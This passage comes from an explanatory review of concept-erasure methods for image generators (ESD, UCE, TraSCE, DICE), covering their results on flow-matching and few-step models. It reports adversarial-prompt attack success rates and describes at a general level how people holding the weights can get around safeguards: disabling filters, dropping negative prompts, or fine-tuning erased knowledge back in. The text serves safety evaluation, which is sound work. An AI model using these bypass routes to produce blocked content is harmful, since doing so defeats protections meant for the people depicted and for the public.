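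Lee and colleagues tested TraSCE independently and got the same 0.45% for nudity on I2P, but UnLearnDiffAtk succeeded 16.9% of the time instead of 0.7%. Against ESD, it succeeded 74.7% of the time instead of 15.5%. Differences this large must come partly from the setup, such as which version of ESD each team ran. TraSCE also removed painting styles and objects poorly in their tests.

### Who runs the sampler

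Anyone who has the weights can run their own sampler and leave out a negative prompt, just as they can leave out a system prompt. The same is true of SLD and TraSCE. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked finished images, but users could easily switch it off because they had the code.

This is the strongest argument for changing the weights. Gandikota and colleagues go further and say that nobody can circumvent ESD, even with access to the weights, but later evidence contradicts that. The attack prompts still produced nudity from ESD models in tests by Jain and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, and the EraseBench paper cites earlier work that recovered erased concepts with specially chosen prompts. Erasure makes misuse harder, but it doesn't make a model safe to publish, since someone with the weights could also train it further. Such training has restored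 supposedly removed knowledge in language models.

### Newer and faster generators

Many newer generators use flow matching, which means they predict a velocity (the direction in which to move the noisy image) instead of the noise. The same guidance arithmetic works with velocities. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes ESD's target as a form of classifier-free guidance, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) includes a version of ESD that uses velocities. It also describes DVE, a training-free method that treats a concept as a direction in the velocity predictions.

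Weight edits designed for older models can do poorly on newer ones. Jain and colleagues compared methods on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model, using the I2P prompts. The unmodified model produced 605 explicit images, compared with 506 after ESD, 173 after UCE and 10 with TraSCE. UCE also lowered image quality considerably. The comparison didn't include a plain negative prompt, so it doesn't show how much of TraSCE's success came from its repair of negative prompting.

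Few-step models make an image in one to four steps, after training to imitate a slower model called the teacher. Many learn to reproduce the teacher's guided output in a single prediction, so the sampler no longer combines predictions with and without the prompt, and normal sampling does not use the negative-prompt formula. Applying the formula anyway would require a second prediction per step and would exaggerate the guidance already in the weights.

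Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, tested whether weight changes still work on such models. They used 1,000 explicit prompts and a detector of exposed body parts. The table shows the percentage of images the detector flagged. EraseAnything is a fine-tuning method for flow-matching models.

| Model | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 24.3 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
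| SD3.5 Turbo, few-step | 32.3 | 15.0 | 29.9 | 22.5 |
| FLUX Dev | 25.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 21.1 |
| FLUX SCFM, few-step | 32.8 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 27.8 |

The few-step models produced more nudity in every column. Ziv and Sharif conclude that erasure is markedly less effective on them, but these models also produced more nudity before erasure. Relative to each model's starting level, EraseAnything removed 39% of the flagged images on SD3.5 Large and only 7% on Turbo, which supports their conclusion. ESD's reduction fell less, from 66% to 53% on the SD3.5 pair and from 78% to 74% on the FLUX pair. UCE removed a larger share on Turbo (30%) than on SD3.5 Large (24%).

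Ziv and Sharif trace the problem partly to the difference between the predictions with and without the concept, which both ESD and negative prompts use as their signal. In SD3.5 Turbo, this difference is larger than in its teacher and points in quite a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.30, where 1 would mean the same direction. Training towards a target based on this difference therefore moves the model away from something other than the concept. Turbo's predictions are also about twice as sensitive to small changes in the weights.

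Their own method, DICE, keeps ESD's target but trains on a different mix of noisy images. It also penalizes drift from the few-step model's original predictions and reduces the model's attention to the forbidden words. On SD3.5 Turbo, DICE cut the share of flagged images to 3.2% with little loss of quality. A second detector still flagged 43% of the images after DICE, compared with 66% before. When an attacker with access to the weights tailored a prompt to each request, between 27% and 50% of the attempts still succeeded, depending on the model.

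Ziv and Sharif didn't test negative prompts or output filters, although their second detector is the filter that came with earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. A service could run this filter on every finished image and withhold any it flags, however few steps the model took. That would also block some harmless images, but it is the obvious baseline for a fast generator that users can reach only through an interface.
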